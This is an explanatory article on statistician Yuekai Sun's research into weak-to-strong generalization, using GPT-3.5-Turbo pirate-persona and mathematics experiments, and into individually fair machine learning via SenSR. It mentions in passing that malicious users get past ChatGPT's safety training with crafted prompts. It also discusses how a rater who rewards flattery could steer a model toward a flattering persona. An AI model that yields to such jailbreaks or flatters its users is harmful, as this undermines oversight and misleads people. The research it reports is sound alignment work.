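# Yuekai Sun on a transfer-learning theory of weak-to-strong generalization

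## Yuekai Sun and the problem of learning from a weaker supervisor

Yuekai Sun is a statistician at the University of Michigan who studies what goes wrong when a machine-learning system meets data unlike the data it learned from, and how statistics can help. Since 2024, he and his co-authors have applied this work to the AI safety problem of how people can keep training AI systems that have become more capable than they are. Researchers study a version of this problem called weak-to-strong generalization, which means training a more capable model on the outputs of a less capable one and getting better results than the less capable one could produce. Sun and his co-authors have also worked on fairness in automated decisions and on cheaper ways to test language models, the systems behind chatbots.

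Sun's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2015 Stanford doctorate in computational and mathematical engineering, with a thesis on high-dimensional statistics, followed by a year as a visiting assistant professor at Berkeley. He joined Michigan in 2016 and received tenure in 2023. Since 2025 he has also been a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models of MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi. From July 2024 to June 2025 he held a $102,000 Superalignment Fast Grant from OpenAI for "A Mathematical Theory of Weak-to-strong Generalization". OpenAI used "superalignment" to mean aligning AI more capable than humans.

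The theory is slightly older than the grant. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues first circulated it in May 2024 and published it at a conference in 2025 as *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*. Seamus Somerstep and Felipe Maia Polo began their doctorates under Sun in 2021, and Sun is the last of the six authors. They concluded that training a strong model directly on a weak model's answers damages the strong model, and that having it rewrite those answers first works better.

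Sun has said little in public about the risks of AI, and interviews or opinion pieces in which he discusses them are hard to find. The main source is *Research*, a statement on his personal website, where he calls AI systems "unreliable and potentially dangerous in the hands of malicious actors" and says his work on alignment and evaluation is meant to help "anticipate and manage AI risks". His examples are mostly from the present day. Genetic risk scores are far less accurate for people of non-European descent, because most subjects in the underlying studies are European, and malicious users can get around ChatGPT's safety training with specially written prompts. He describes the poor understanding of such mismatches between training and use as a technical debt, meaning postponed work that makes later dangers harder to foresee. He also argues that making a system fair or safe need not reduce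 its performance and can even improve it on unfamiliar data. The statement contains no policy proposal or estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. The abstract of Sun's 2024 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, *Transfer learning for weak-to-strong generalization*, is nearly identical to the paper's.

### A weak model in place of a human

The problem in its current form comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). AI companies steer their models largely with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the highly rated kind more common. This method depends on raters who can tell good answers from bad ones. The paper's example is an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human rater could reliably say whether the code does what the user wanted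 or is safe to run.

Nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on in 2023, so the OpenAI team used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger model in place of the superhuman one. They trained the small model on correct answers to some task and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned the large model on those labels, including the mistakes (fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text). For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on the correct answers and used its performance as a ceiling.

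Burns and colleagues hoped the large model would draw on what it had already learned instead of copying the small model, errors and all, even though the training rewards copying. A model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal representation of whether code follows the user's instructions. In that case, the weak labels only have to elicit an existing ability rather than teach a new one.

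Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. They defined it with a picture; *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), one of the later papers to adopt the set-up, writes it out:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model gets 60 percent of test questions right, the large model trained on its labels gets 72 percent, and the large model trained on correct answers gets 80 percent. Training on the weak labels recovered 12 of the 20 points in the gap, so the PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher.

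The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, then OpenAI's strongest, whose training compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but the margins varied widely. On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was at the level of the much older GPT-2. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the weakest teachers. On reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, PGR was roughly 10 percent. This last result is discouraging because companies use reward modelling to align chatbots.

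Small changes often improved the results, though none helped in every setting. The most effective change on the language tasks was to add a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

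Burns and colleagues also pointed out that plain fine-tuning should in theory gain nothing with unlimited data, because a student that fits the weak labels perfectly reproduces the teacher and has a PGR of zero. Their own students had limited data and went through it only a few times, yet some began to pick up the teacher's errors. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then started to fall before it had gone through the training data once. Accuracy typically kept rising throughout training when the gap was small. They named two ways their experiment may be easier than the real problem. Future models will probably represent human behaviour very well, which would make a human supervisor's errors easier to copy than a small model's. And GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could already do these tasks, while no such text exists for superhuman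 tasks.

Another problem with PGR is that it compares the student only with its teacher and the ceiling, not with the strong model before it was trained on weak labels. In the example above, suppose the large model could already score 75 percent from a simple prompt. Its PGR would still be 0.6, even though training lowered its score by three points. Somerstep and colleagues therefore set a harder test, counting weak-to-strong generalization as having occurred only if the trained model outperforms the strong model without weak supervision.

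Burns (2023) presented the work in a December 2023 talk, also titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and announced more than two million dollars in prizes for research on the question. OpenAI then moved that money into the Fast Grants programme, which later funded Sun. Theorists soon took up the question. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for instance, derives limits on the student's error from the teacher's accuracy and calibration.

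### Transfer learning and its kinds of shift

Sun and his co-authors came to the problem from transfer learning, the branch of statistics that uses data from one setting to do well in another. Statisticians call the distribution with plentiful data the source and the distribution on which they want to do well the target. In *A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning*, Maity, Dutta, Sun and colleagues (2021) worked on a typical case, predicting ten-year mortality for people of Asian ancestry in the UK Biobank, a British health database in which most participants have European ancestry. Discarding the European records would waste nearly all the data, but applying them unchanged might give wrong answers for people of Asian ancestry.

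How much carries over depends on what the two populations have in common. Let X denote what one observes about a case and Y what one wants to predict. Maity, Sun and Banerjee (2020), in *Minimax optimal approaches to the label shift problem*, distinguish three common patterns.

In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but the relation between X and Y doesn't. One clinic may see older patients than another, but patients of the same age with the same symptoms are equally likely to be ill at both.

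Label shift is the reverse case, in which the shares of the outcomes change but each outcome looks the same as before. During an epidemic, more people are sick, but the sick have the same symptoms. This change alone can make a diagnosis wrong. Suppose a cough is four times as common among the sick as among the healthy. When one person in ten is sick, someone with a cough has a 31 percent chance of being ill. When half the population is sick, that chance is 80 percent.

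Posterior drift is a change in the relation between X and Y, as when a new treatment lowers the rate of a disease in one group. Knowing that the relation has changed doesn't tell a statistician how it changed, so they have to add an assumption that ties the new relation to the old. In the Biobank study, Maity and colleagues assumed that the log-odds of death in the target population equal those in the source population plus a linear correction. A small number of target records can be enough to estimate this correction, though too few to fit a whole new model.

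The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Reweighting the training cases can correct covariate shift, while label shift can also be corrected by recalibrating the predicted probabilities with Bayes' theorem. In *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022) developed statistical tests to identify which kind of shift has occurred.

### The pirate and the film star

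Somerstep and colleagues treat the strong model before alignment as the source and the same model after alignment as the target. In their running example, the goal is to have GPT-3.5-Turbo, the strong model, answer every question like a pirate without becoming less accurate. The teacher is Falcon-7B, a small open model instructed to talk like a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon-7B answered in the desired style, with an "Ahoy, me hearties!", but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. Because a persona has nothing to do with accuracy, the researchers can score the two separately.

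This problem is harder than the Biobank one in that the trainer doesn't have even a few correct target answers. Every available pirate answer comes from Falcon-7B. But the trainer can ask the strong model as many questions as they like.

To connect the two models, the authors use an idea from earlier research on language models. A model that has learned from a huge variety of text can produce many kinds of behaviour, and an unobserved variable determines which kind appears. They call this variable a latent concept; it may be a persona or a task. On this account, the probability of an answer is an average over concepts:

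P(answer | prompt) = Σₖ P(answer | question, concept k) × P(concept k | prompt)

Examples in the prompt affect the answer by changing the last factor, the probability of each concept.

The formal model strips this down until one can prove things about it. A question X becomes a list of d numbers, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and an answer Y becomes a single number. Each concept k has its own vector βₖ, and the answer under that concept is βₖ·X (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up) plus random noise with variance σ². Writing N(m, σ²) for a bell curve centred on m, the unaligned strong model is

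P(Y | X) = Σₖ αₖ N(βₖ·X, σ²)

where the weights αₖ are at least zero and sum to one. Statisticians know this as a mixture of linear regressions. It is as if the model drew a concept at random for each question, concept k with probability αₖ, and then answered by that concept's rule. For GPT-3.5-Turbo nearly all the weight lies on the ordinary personas of an AI assistant and very little on the pirate. The trainer sees the answer but never which concept produced it.

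The aligned strong model is a single component of that mixture, the desired concept k∗:

Q(Y | X) = N(βₖ∗·X, σ²)

In the example, k∗ is the pirate who names Paul Newman. The questions have the same distribution in the source and target and only the answers differ, so in transfer-learning terms this is posterior drift. The assumption that connects the source to the target looks more like label shift, with the persona in place of the disease. The components stay the same and only their weights change, with all of the weight on k∗ in the target.

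The weak model's answer, Y′, follows the right concept with reduced ability, which can take two forms. A noisy weak model is right on average but more erratic, so Y′ follows N(βₖ∗·X, σ² + σ′²), where σ′² measures the extra noise. A biased weak model follows N(βʷ·X, σ²), where βʷ is a distorted version of βₖ∗. Falcon-7B would show something like noise if it occasionally named a random wrong actor, and bias if it credited every Western to John Wayne. Asking more questions would not average the bias away. In this scheme, alignment refers to which concept a model draws on, and capability to how faithfully it applies that concept.

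Sun and his coauthors also assume that the vectors βₖ are orthonormal. Each has length one and any two are at right angles, so the rule for one persona has no component along the rule for another. The biased vector βʷ may overlap with βₖ∗ to any degree from 0 to 1, but it must be at right angles to the vector for every other concept.

In a made-up example, the ordinary assistant has the vector (1, 0, 0) with weight 0.95, the true pirate has (0, 1, 0) with weight 0.05, and the biased weak model has (0, 0.6, 0.8). The weak model's overlap with the true pirate is 0.6, and its overlap with the ordinary assistant is zero, as the assumption requires. For the question (0.5, −0.8, 0.5), ignoring noise, the assistant's answer is 0.5, the true pirate's is −0.8, and the weak model's is −0.08.

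Each of these assumptions rules something out. The strong model must already have the accurate pirate among its concepts, with a weight above zero. This expresses the hope of Burns and colleagues as an equation, and it excludes any desired behaviour that the strong model has never learned in any form. The right-angle condition on βʷ means that the weak model's mistakes must not look like some other persona. That seems reasonable for a muddled film credit, but it is less obviously safe for human overseers, whose errors can follow a pattern. A rater who reliably prefers flattering answers may be steering the model towards a flatterer persona, which a large model has probably learned too. For the straight-line rules, the authors rely partly on a theorem by Pathak and colleagues, who proved that a transformer, the design behind current language models, can compute predictions from a mixture of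 regressions. The theorem shows that such a transformer exists, but it doesn't establish that GPT-3.5-Turbo works this way.

What the trainer has, then, is a set of questions with the weak model's answers and the ability to sample from the strong model. From these they must produce an estimate β̂ of the pirate's vector. The authors judge it by its excess risk, the average squared distance between its answers and the accurate pirate's:

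R(β̂) = E[(βₖ∗·X − β̂·X)²]

In the made-up case, a perfect copy of the weak model has an excess risk of about 0.27. The unaligned strong model's average answer, which is almost entirely the ordinary assistant's, has an excess risk of about 0.60, and the accurate pirate has an excess risk of zero.

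## When a weak supervisor can bring out what a strong model knows

### Training directly on the weak answers

The simplest use of the weak model's answers is to fine-tune the strong model on them. Somerstep and colleagues describe this weak training as a compromise between fitting the weak answers and staying close to the original model. In their formal model, it picks the vector β that minimises

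(1/n) Σᵢ (y′ᵢ − β·xᵢ)² + (η/2) ‖β − β̄‖²

Here β̄ = Σₖ αₖβₖ is the strong model's average rule before alignment, and η sets how firmly training holds on to it. The second term reflects the fact that fine-tuning is usually brief and often changes only some of a model's weights. (The paper's definition has a minus sign before this term, but its proof uses the plus sign shown here.)

With plentiful data, and with η suitably rescaled, the result is a weighted average of the weak model's vector and β̄. The weak vector gets weight 1/(1+η) and β̄ gets the rest. For a biased weak model, Proposition 3.2 puts a floor under the expected error:

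E[R(β̂)] ≥ (1/(1+η))² ε²_weak + (η/(1+η))² ε²_source + (η/(1+η)²)(1 − αₖ∗)(1 − βₖ∗·βʷ)

The two ε² terms are squared biases, the squared distances from the weak vector and from β̄ to the right concept's vector. The bound holds up to a constant factor because, with these questions, the excess risk is a third of the squared distance.

Suppose the strong model has two concepts, with a weight of 0.25 on the right one and 0.75 on the wrong one. The weak model's vector has length one and an overlap of 0.8 with the right concept. The squared bias is then 1.125 for the untouched strong model and 0.40 after pure weak training. The best blend puts a weight of 0.80 on the weak vector and brings the squared bias to about 0.35. (That figure comes from expanding the square exactly. The published bound counts the last term once instead of twice, so it is valid but slightly low.)

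More data doesn't help because no average of the weak model's rule and the untouched model's can match the right rule. Along the right rule's direction, the right rule has a component of 1, the weak model's rule has 0.8, and the untouched model's has 0.25.

Weak training does beat the untouched model in this example, because most of the untouched model's error comes from using the wrong concept. Training corrects that error, but the student picks up the weak model's mistakes. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed in a similar way after training on Falcon-7B's pirate answers. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the original model listed "conduct" and "construct". The trained model said, in pirate dialect, that it would instruct the user to come up with rhymes.

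A noisy but unbiased weak model does less harm. When η is zero, training on its answers converges to the right rule, though it needs more data than training on correct answers would.

### Having the strong model rewrite the answers

The alternative is relabelling, called refinement in the paper. The trainer sets aside a few of the weakly labelled questions as examples. For each remaining question, they prompt the unaligned strong model with those examples and then the question, and it writes a new answer. They then fine-tune the strong model on the new answers, without the examples in the prompt. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was given some of Falcon-7B's pirate answers as examples, it kept the "Ahoy, me hearties!" but correctly named Paul Newman as the actor who played Billy the Kid.

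The idea is that the desired rule lies in the convex hull of the strong model's concepts, the set of all weighted averages of their rules. Replacing the weak answers with the nearest point in that set removes errors that no mixture of the strong model's concepts could produce. In the two-concept example, the nearest point gives the right concept a weight of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, which cuts the squared bias from 0.40 to 0.02. Nobody can do this calculation for a real language model because its concepts are hidden, so the method relies on in-context learning instead.

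The authors assume that the strong model treats the examples in its prompt as independent and weighs each concept by how well it predicts them. Concept k ends up with a weight proportional to

αₖ exp(−Σⱼ (y′ⱼ − βₖ·xⱼ)²)

The strong model cannot detect that the examples are flawed, but it can still find the right concept if that concept fits them better than any other. In the example, the weak vector's squared distance is 0.4 from the right concept and 2 from the wrong one. If the overlap fell to 0.4, the right concept would still be closer, with a squared distance of 1.2 compared with 2.

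Theorem 4.3 turns this into a bound on the excess risk after relabelling:

R(β̂) ≲ dσ²/n + Σ_{k≠k∗} (αₖ/αₖ∗) e^(−mρ)

Here n is the number of relabelled training questions and m is the number of examples in the prompt. The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The first term is ordinary estimation error, and the second is the error from sometimes inferring the wrong concept. The rate ρ is (βₖ∗·βʷ)²/36σ² for a biased weak model and 1/(16(σ² + σ′²)) for a noisy one.

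Halving the overlap quadruples the number of examples needed to make the second term equally small. With a noise variance σ² of 0.25 and an overlap of 0.8, the term is about 0.002 when the prompt holds 100 examples. With an overlap of 0.4, it is about 0.5 for the same prompt length, and reducing it to 0.002 takes 400 examples.

All of this fails if the teacher's errors look like another concept that the strong model knows. The strong model would then infer the wrong concept, and more examples would only make it more confident. A rater who rewards flattery could be such a teacher. The right-angle assumption on the weak vector excludes this case from the main theorem. Appendix B extends the analysis to a more realistic model of text, in which the examples are no longer independent, but the authors still have to exclude such teachers by assumption, calling the case "obviously problematic for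 concept inference".

The authors ran into a version of this problem. They tried to get a model to write more often about women in 52 male-dominated jobs, using biographies of famous women into which a GPT model had inserted factual errors. One described the astronomer Vera Rubin as a botanist who had won the Nobel Prize in Literature. When they asked the strong model to infer the values behind these biographies, it picked up what they call "toxic values", apparently because the errors belittled the women's achievements.

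Their remedy was to have the strong model improve one biography at a time without inferring anything. GPT-3.5-Turbo originally scored 8.97 out of 10 for accuracy and wrote about women in 71 percent of its stories. After weak training, its accuracy fell to 7.80 and the share of stories about women rose to 100 percent. After training on the improved biographies, the figures were 9.03 and 96 percent. The remedy worked because a strong model can recognise factual errors without being told, so it would be less useful against a bias that the strong model shares.

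### Pirates, mathematics and analogies

Somerstep and colleagues tested relabelling on three tasks, with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini as the strong students and small open models such as Llama-2-7B and Falcon-7B as teachers. The students had to learn the pirate persona from 100 training questions, solve mathematical word problems, and explain scientific ideas through analogies. They never received an instruction describing the desired behaviour, so they could learn it only from the training answers.

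For the pirate and analogy tasks, GPT-4o scored content and style separately from 1 to 10, averaging ten ratings per answer. The pirate tests used 100-question versions of two standard benchmarks, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval. GPT-4o-mini received these scores after learning from Llama-2:

| Method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
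| Relabelling | 7.33 | 7.99 | 8.08 | 6.71 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.79 | 8.42 | 6.14 | 8.65 |
| Auxiliary-loss proxy | 7.92 | 2.38 | 8.58 | 2.42 |

In bootstrapping, the weak model trains GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then trains GPT-4o-mini. The student learned to talk like a pirate but lost much of its accuracy. The third method stands in for the confidence term that worked well for Burns and colleagues. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't allow changes to the training objective, so the researchers included each question twice, once with the weak model's answer and once with the strong model's own. This preserved the content but lost most of the pirate style. Proposition 3.2 predicts that trade-off, since adding the strong model's own answers amounts to raising η. Including each question twice is a crude substitute for the confidence term, and the comparison doesn't show how the original method would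 have done.

Relabelling did best overall, but its style scores depended on the teacher. With Falcon-7B as the teacher, they fell to 5.70 on TruthfulQA and 4.10 on AlpacaEval. On the analogy task, relabelling also protected accuracy better than weak training. Style scores improved in a variant where the strong model first described the teacher's style in one sentence and then followed that description when answering new questions.

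The judge's instructions for the content score mentioned helpfulness, depth, creativity and level of detail as well as accuracy, so part of the fall after weak training may come from shorter answers. Factual errors clearly caused some of the fall. One weakly trained model claimed that porcupines attack by shooting their quills, and received 3.15 for content and 8.25 for style.

The authors' stricter test is whether the student beats the untouched strong model, and the mathematics task is the best place to apply it. In the pirate task, the untouched model sets the standard for accuracy, so a student can at best lose little. For mathematics, the teachers first trained on correct solutions, and GPT-4o checked both the reasoning and the final answer against a key. Weak training did not improve GPT-3.5-Turbo with any of the three teachers, on either school-level or competition problems, and often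 made it substantially worse. Relabelling did improve it. For GPT-4o-mini, relabelling beat weak training but improved little on the untouched model, and the authors suggest that more sophisticated methods may be needed.

These experiments give the theory only loose support. The prompts held five examples for the pirate task, three for the school-level problems and two for the competition problems. With a prompt of five examples, the wrong-concept term in the worked example is about 2.1, which is larger than the untouched model's squared bias, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful. Relabelling probably worked anyway because a single pirate answer reveals far more about the persona than one noisy number does in the formal model.

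Both students date from 2023–24, and relabelling does not seem to have been tested on the much more capable models of 2026. Such a test would be useful because GPT-4o-mini, the stronger of the two students, gained less in mathematics.

### What more training data cannot fix

A year later, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) asked in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* whether any method could improve on relabelling. They kept the idea of latent concepts but allowed much more general rules than straight lines. They proved that neither weak training nor relabelling generally provides a consistent estimator, one that converges to the desired behaviour as the data grow.

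For weak training the reason is the same as before, since both ingredients of the blend are biased. For relabelling, the trouble is that the strong model sometimes misreads the examples. The share of relabelled answers that follow concept k is

q̂(k) = Σ_{k′} q(k′) × P(strong model infers k when the teacher used k′)

where q(k′) is the share of concept k′ in the desired behaviour. Suppose the strong model takes the pirate examples for ordinary assistant answers one time in five. Then a fifth of the relabelled answers will be in the ordinary style, whether there are a thousand of them or a million. In the two-concept example, this leaves a squared bias of 0.08.

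This is consistent with Theorem 4.3, in which the error can shrink to zero. The theorem's wrong-concept term depends on the number of examples in each prompt, not the number of training questions, and it vanishes as the prompts get longer. The 2025 result adds training questions but keeps the prompt length fixed, so the term doesn't shrink. Someone using relabelling should therefore put extra weak answers into longer prompts before collecting more questions, provided that the right concept is the best explanation of those answers.

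Somerstep and colleagues also found a consistent procedure. It first separates the strong model's outputs into concepts and estimates the rule for each. It does the same for the weak model's answers to learn how often each concept appears there, then matches each weak concept to the nearest strong one. The final model combines the strong model's rules with the weak model's proportions. In the pirate example, the weak model would indicate only that every answer should come from the pirate, and the strong model would supply the facts.

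The matching step again requires the teacher's version of a concept to be closer to the right concept than to any other. The procedure is also hard to carry out, and the authors describe it as idealised and possibly unsuited to tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Even in the straight-line model, their error bound shrinks only in inverse proportion to the eighth root of the sample size, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes 256 times as much data.

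The researchers tried a simplified version on the pirate task. They grouped the strong model's answers by similarity, picked the group that most resembled the weak answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on it. The student learned the persona without losing accuracy, while relabelling preserved accuracy but transferred the persona incompletely. This was an easy case because they assumed a strong model that already produced both personas, whereas an ordinary assistant rarely talks like a pirate unprompted.

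In a separate comparison on school-level mathematics, GPT-3.5-Turbo did better after training on GPT-4o's answers than after relabelling. Part of that gap may come from knowledge that GPT-4o had and GPT-3.5-Turbo lacked, which no relabelling could have supplied.

### Theories in which weak training works

Other theorists have proved that a weak supervisor can successfully train a strong model. Their results are compatible with Proposition 3.2 because they make different assumptions about what happens when a student is trained to copy its teacher's mistakes. They also test only whether the student outperforms its teacher, which is easier than improving on its own performance before this training.

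In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) study classification, where each answer is one of a fixed set of labels. They assume that wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text, and that the student usually gives neighbours the same label. To copy one mistake, the student would then have to mislabel many of the neighbours too, so it fits the labels better by ignoring the mistake.

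In their example, a teacher marks a review as positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly and learn nothing more, but one that starts from a good representation of sentence meaning can improve on it.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that the student chooses from a convex set of functions, meaning that any average of two functions in the set is also in it. They also assume that the set contains the right function. If the student picks the function closest to the teacher's, then

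student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where misfit is the remaining squared disagreement between student and teacher. The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. Their assumption about the set holds when training adjusts only a network's last layer, a common shortcut.

This inequality explains much of the disagreement with Somerstep and colleagues. In their model, weak training can produce any straight-line rule, including the teacher's biased one, so apart from noise the misfit and the guaranteed gain are both zero. When the student is restricted to the convex hull of the strong model's concepts, it cannot copy the teacher exactly. In the worked example, the misfit becomes 0.38, which equals the drop in squared bias from 0.40 to 0.02.

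Wu and Sahai (2024) showed in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* that a student can also copy its teacher's labels perfectly and still outperform the teacher. Their student has far more features than training examples, and its features emphasise the true signal more than the teacher's do. The teacher's labels are barely more accurate than coin flips. With too few labels, the student's accuracy is also close to chance, but past a certain number its accuracy on new examples approaches 100 percent. The weak signal accumulates in the emphasised direction, while the errors spread over a huge number of other directions and have little effect. They present this as a counterexample to the view that weak training tends not to work. The result depends on the number of features growing along with the data, whereas Somerstep and colleagues hold it fixed.

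All of these theories assume that the student has useful knowledge or a good representation, and two papers from May 2026 examine how training uses it. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a small neural network learning to predict rewards. Pre-training has narrowed the search for the relevant feature to a limited set of directions but has not identified the right one. Awano and Suzuki prove that many small training steps on a transformed version of the weak model's output can find it. The amount of data needed depends on the size of that set, not on the full number of input dimensions.

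They also prove that the network can keep its other learned features, which bears on the worry that weak supervision damages a strong model. In a simulation with two related tasks, the neurons for the second task stayed almost perfectly aligned with their feature while the network learned the first task. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels pulled them towards the first task's feature. But the two methods used different inputs as well as different labels, so the advantage doesn't come from weak labels alone. The network is guaranteed to learn the new feature only up to a level of accuracy set partly by the weak model's errors. The experiments used only synthetic data, and the proofs cover only the network's first layer.

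Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how much pre-training a student needs. In their model, a student that starts from random weights fails on hard tasks even with correct labels. Pre-training can place it close enough to the answer for weak labels to pull it closer. Their bound on the student's remaining squared distance from the truth approaches

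7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

The first term comes from the size and randomness of the training steps. In the second, φ measures how far the teacher's bias pushes training off course, and μ measures how strongly training pulls towards the truth. Smaller steps reduce the first term, but only a better teacher or a stronger pull reduces the second. An upper bound doesn't prove that the student must stop improving there, but in simulations the students did level off and, with further training, slowly drifted back towards the teacher's level.

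Yao and colleagues then tested 471 snapshots of two open language models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, saved at successive points in pre-training. The task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, and models with about a billion parameters served as teachers. Students made from roughly the first 15 Pythia snapshots failed to beat their teacher. Students made from later snapshots did beat it, and their scores then levelled off. Success correlated with how easily a linear classifier could detect the relevant concept in the model's internal activity, which fits the idea that weak labels elicit knowledge the model already has. The tests covered helpfulness and harmlessness but not mathematics or code.

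The ceiling remains a practical problem. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between students of weak teachers and models trained on correct labels, and tries to narrow it by learning which of the teacher's labels to trust. Theorists are still working out when a student outperforms its teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (October 2026) derives necessary and sufficient conditions, but for networks much simpler than a language model.

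## Treating similar people alike, and fairness when the population changes

Before studying weak supervisors, Sun and his co-authors spent several years working on models that pick up unwanted patterns from their training data. A model trained on past hiring or pay records may learn to give weight to race or sex, even when those traits aren't among its inputs, because other features can serve as proxies for them.

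Most researchers working on this problem require equal statistics across groups. For example, they might require a tool that predicts reoffending to have the same false-positive rate for Black and white defendants. Such rules are easy to check but guarantee little to any one person. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, describes a college that vets its majority applicants carefully and then admits a proportionate number of minority applicants at random. The admission rates would match, but a hard-working minority applicant who was rejected by chance would have good reason to complain.

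Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed it in 2012 as the requirement that a model h satisfy, for every pair of people x₁ and x₂,

D(h(x₁), h(x₂)) ≤ L · d(x₁, x₂)

Here d is the fair metric, D measures how differently the model treats the two people, and L is the difference in treatment allowed per unit of distance. Fleisher gives the example of two college applicants from the same school with similar grades and test scores, one of whom has a less wealthy family. If the metric ignores wealth, the distance between them might be 0.01. With L = 1, their scores may then differ by at most 0.01, so a model that scores them 0.9 and 0.7 breaks the rule.

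*Average Individual Fairness* (2019) describes a trade-off between group and individual definitions of fairness. Group definitions give individuals only weak guarantees, while individual definitions give strong ones but require either strong assumptions about the data or a metric that society agrees on.

### Who counts as similar

The main objection to individual fairness is that someone must make a moral judgement about who counts as similar before the formula can be applied. Fleisher imagines two universities. The first has a history of favouring white applicants, and its admissions model learns to do the same. The model predicts success accurately, because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. The second university practises affirmative action, and its model learns to add points to Black applicants' test scores.

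For each university, one can write a metric under which its model treats similar people similarly. At the second university, a white applicant with a score of 1400 might count as close to a Black applicant with 1250. The formula does not determine which metric is fair. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness cannot define fairness, though it can be one useful tool among several. He adds that some moral values may not be measurable on a common scale, in which case no single distance could represent similarity.

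He also points out that a model that rejects every applicant satisfies the rule perfectly. One could reply that rejecting everyone is wrong for some reason other than unfairness. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that fairness should be defined by comparisons between people, which would support that reply. Fleisher finds the reply unconvincing, because the rejected applicants could rightly call their treatment unfair, and a definition that permits such treatment does little to make machine learning more ethical.

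Dwork and colleagues left the choice of metric to regulators or civil rights organisations, but for most tasks nobody has supplied one. Sun writes that people dismissed individual fairness as impractical because it lacked both metrics and practical training algorithms. The claim about algorithms is a little strong, because Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, had already given efficient ones for linear and logistic models that work once someone supplies the metric. They also showed that a model can satisfy the strict rule on its training data and still break it in the wider population, so they required only that it hold for nearly all randomly chosen pairs.

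### Training against the worst comparable case

In *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (2019), Yurochkin, Bower and Sun proposed SenSR, a four-step method that also works for neural networks.

The first is to find the directions in the data that carry information about a protected trait. If the data include the trait for at least some people, the researchers fit a logistic regression that predicts it from the other features, and the vector of coefficients is the sensitive direction. If the data don't include the trait, they take a group of examples that should count as alike, such as first names, and find the main directions in which those examples vary.

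The second step is to build a metric that ignores those directions:

d(x₁, x₂)² = (x₁ − x₂)ᵀ(I − P)(x₁ − x₂)

The matrix P picks out the part of a difference that lies along the sensitive directions, and I − P keeps the rest. Suppose each person has two features (a, b), and only the first carries the trait. Then d² is (b₁ − b₂)². People at (0, 1) and (3, 1) are three units apart by ordinary distance, but their fair distance is zero. People at (0, 1) and (0, 2) are one unit apart by both measures.

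Choosing this metric involves a moral judgement that a difference in the protected trait should never count. Fleisher calls the method promising but notes that it cannot treat affirmative action as fair.

The third step is a search for comparable people on whom the model does badly. Economists do something similar when they send employers identical résumés under different names. For each training example xᵢ with correct label yᵢ, SenSR looks for the x that maximises

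ℓ(h(x), yᵢ) − λ d(x, xᵢ)²

where ℓ is the model's loss, a measure of its error, and λ is the price of moving away from the original person. Moves along a sensitive direction are free. The search can also reach combinations of features that no one in the data has, and so find unfairness that the data alone would not reveal.

In the fourth step, the algorithm adjusts the model to do better on these hypothetical people, who keep the original labels, and then searches again. Taken together, the steps aim at a robust objective:

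min_h max_{P: W(P, Pₙ) ≤ ε} E_P[ℓ(h(X), Y)]

P now stands for a data distribution and Pₙ for the training data. W is the smallest average squared fair distance that examples must move to turn one into the other, with their labels unchanged. The model must therefore do well on the worst data set an auditor could construct while keeping W within the limit ε. The algorithm adjusts λ as it runs to keep the average move within that limit.

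In the two-feature example, suppose a linear classifier gives some weight to a. The search can, without penalty, move a as far as its range allows in whichever direction makes the classifier more wrong. Training counters this by pushing the weight on a towards zero.

SenSR differs from the 2012 definition in two ways. It compares the model's answers on hypothetical people with the correct label, so it rewards accuracy as well as consistency. And it limits the average loss over a data set, so it can miss a few badly treated pairs. The method also requires at least one of the models it can choose from to be both fair and accurate.

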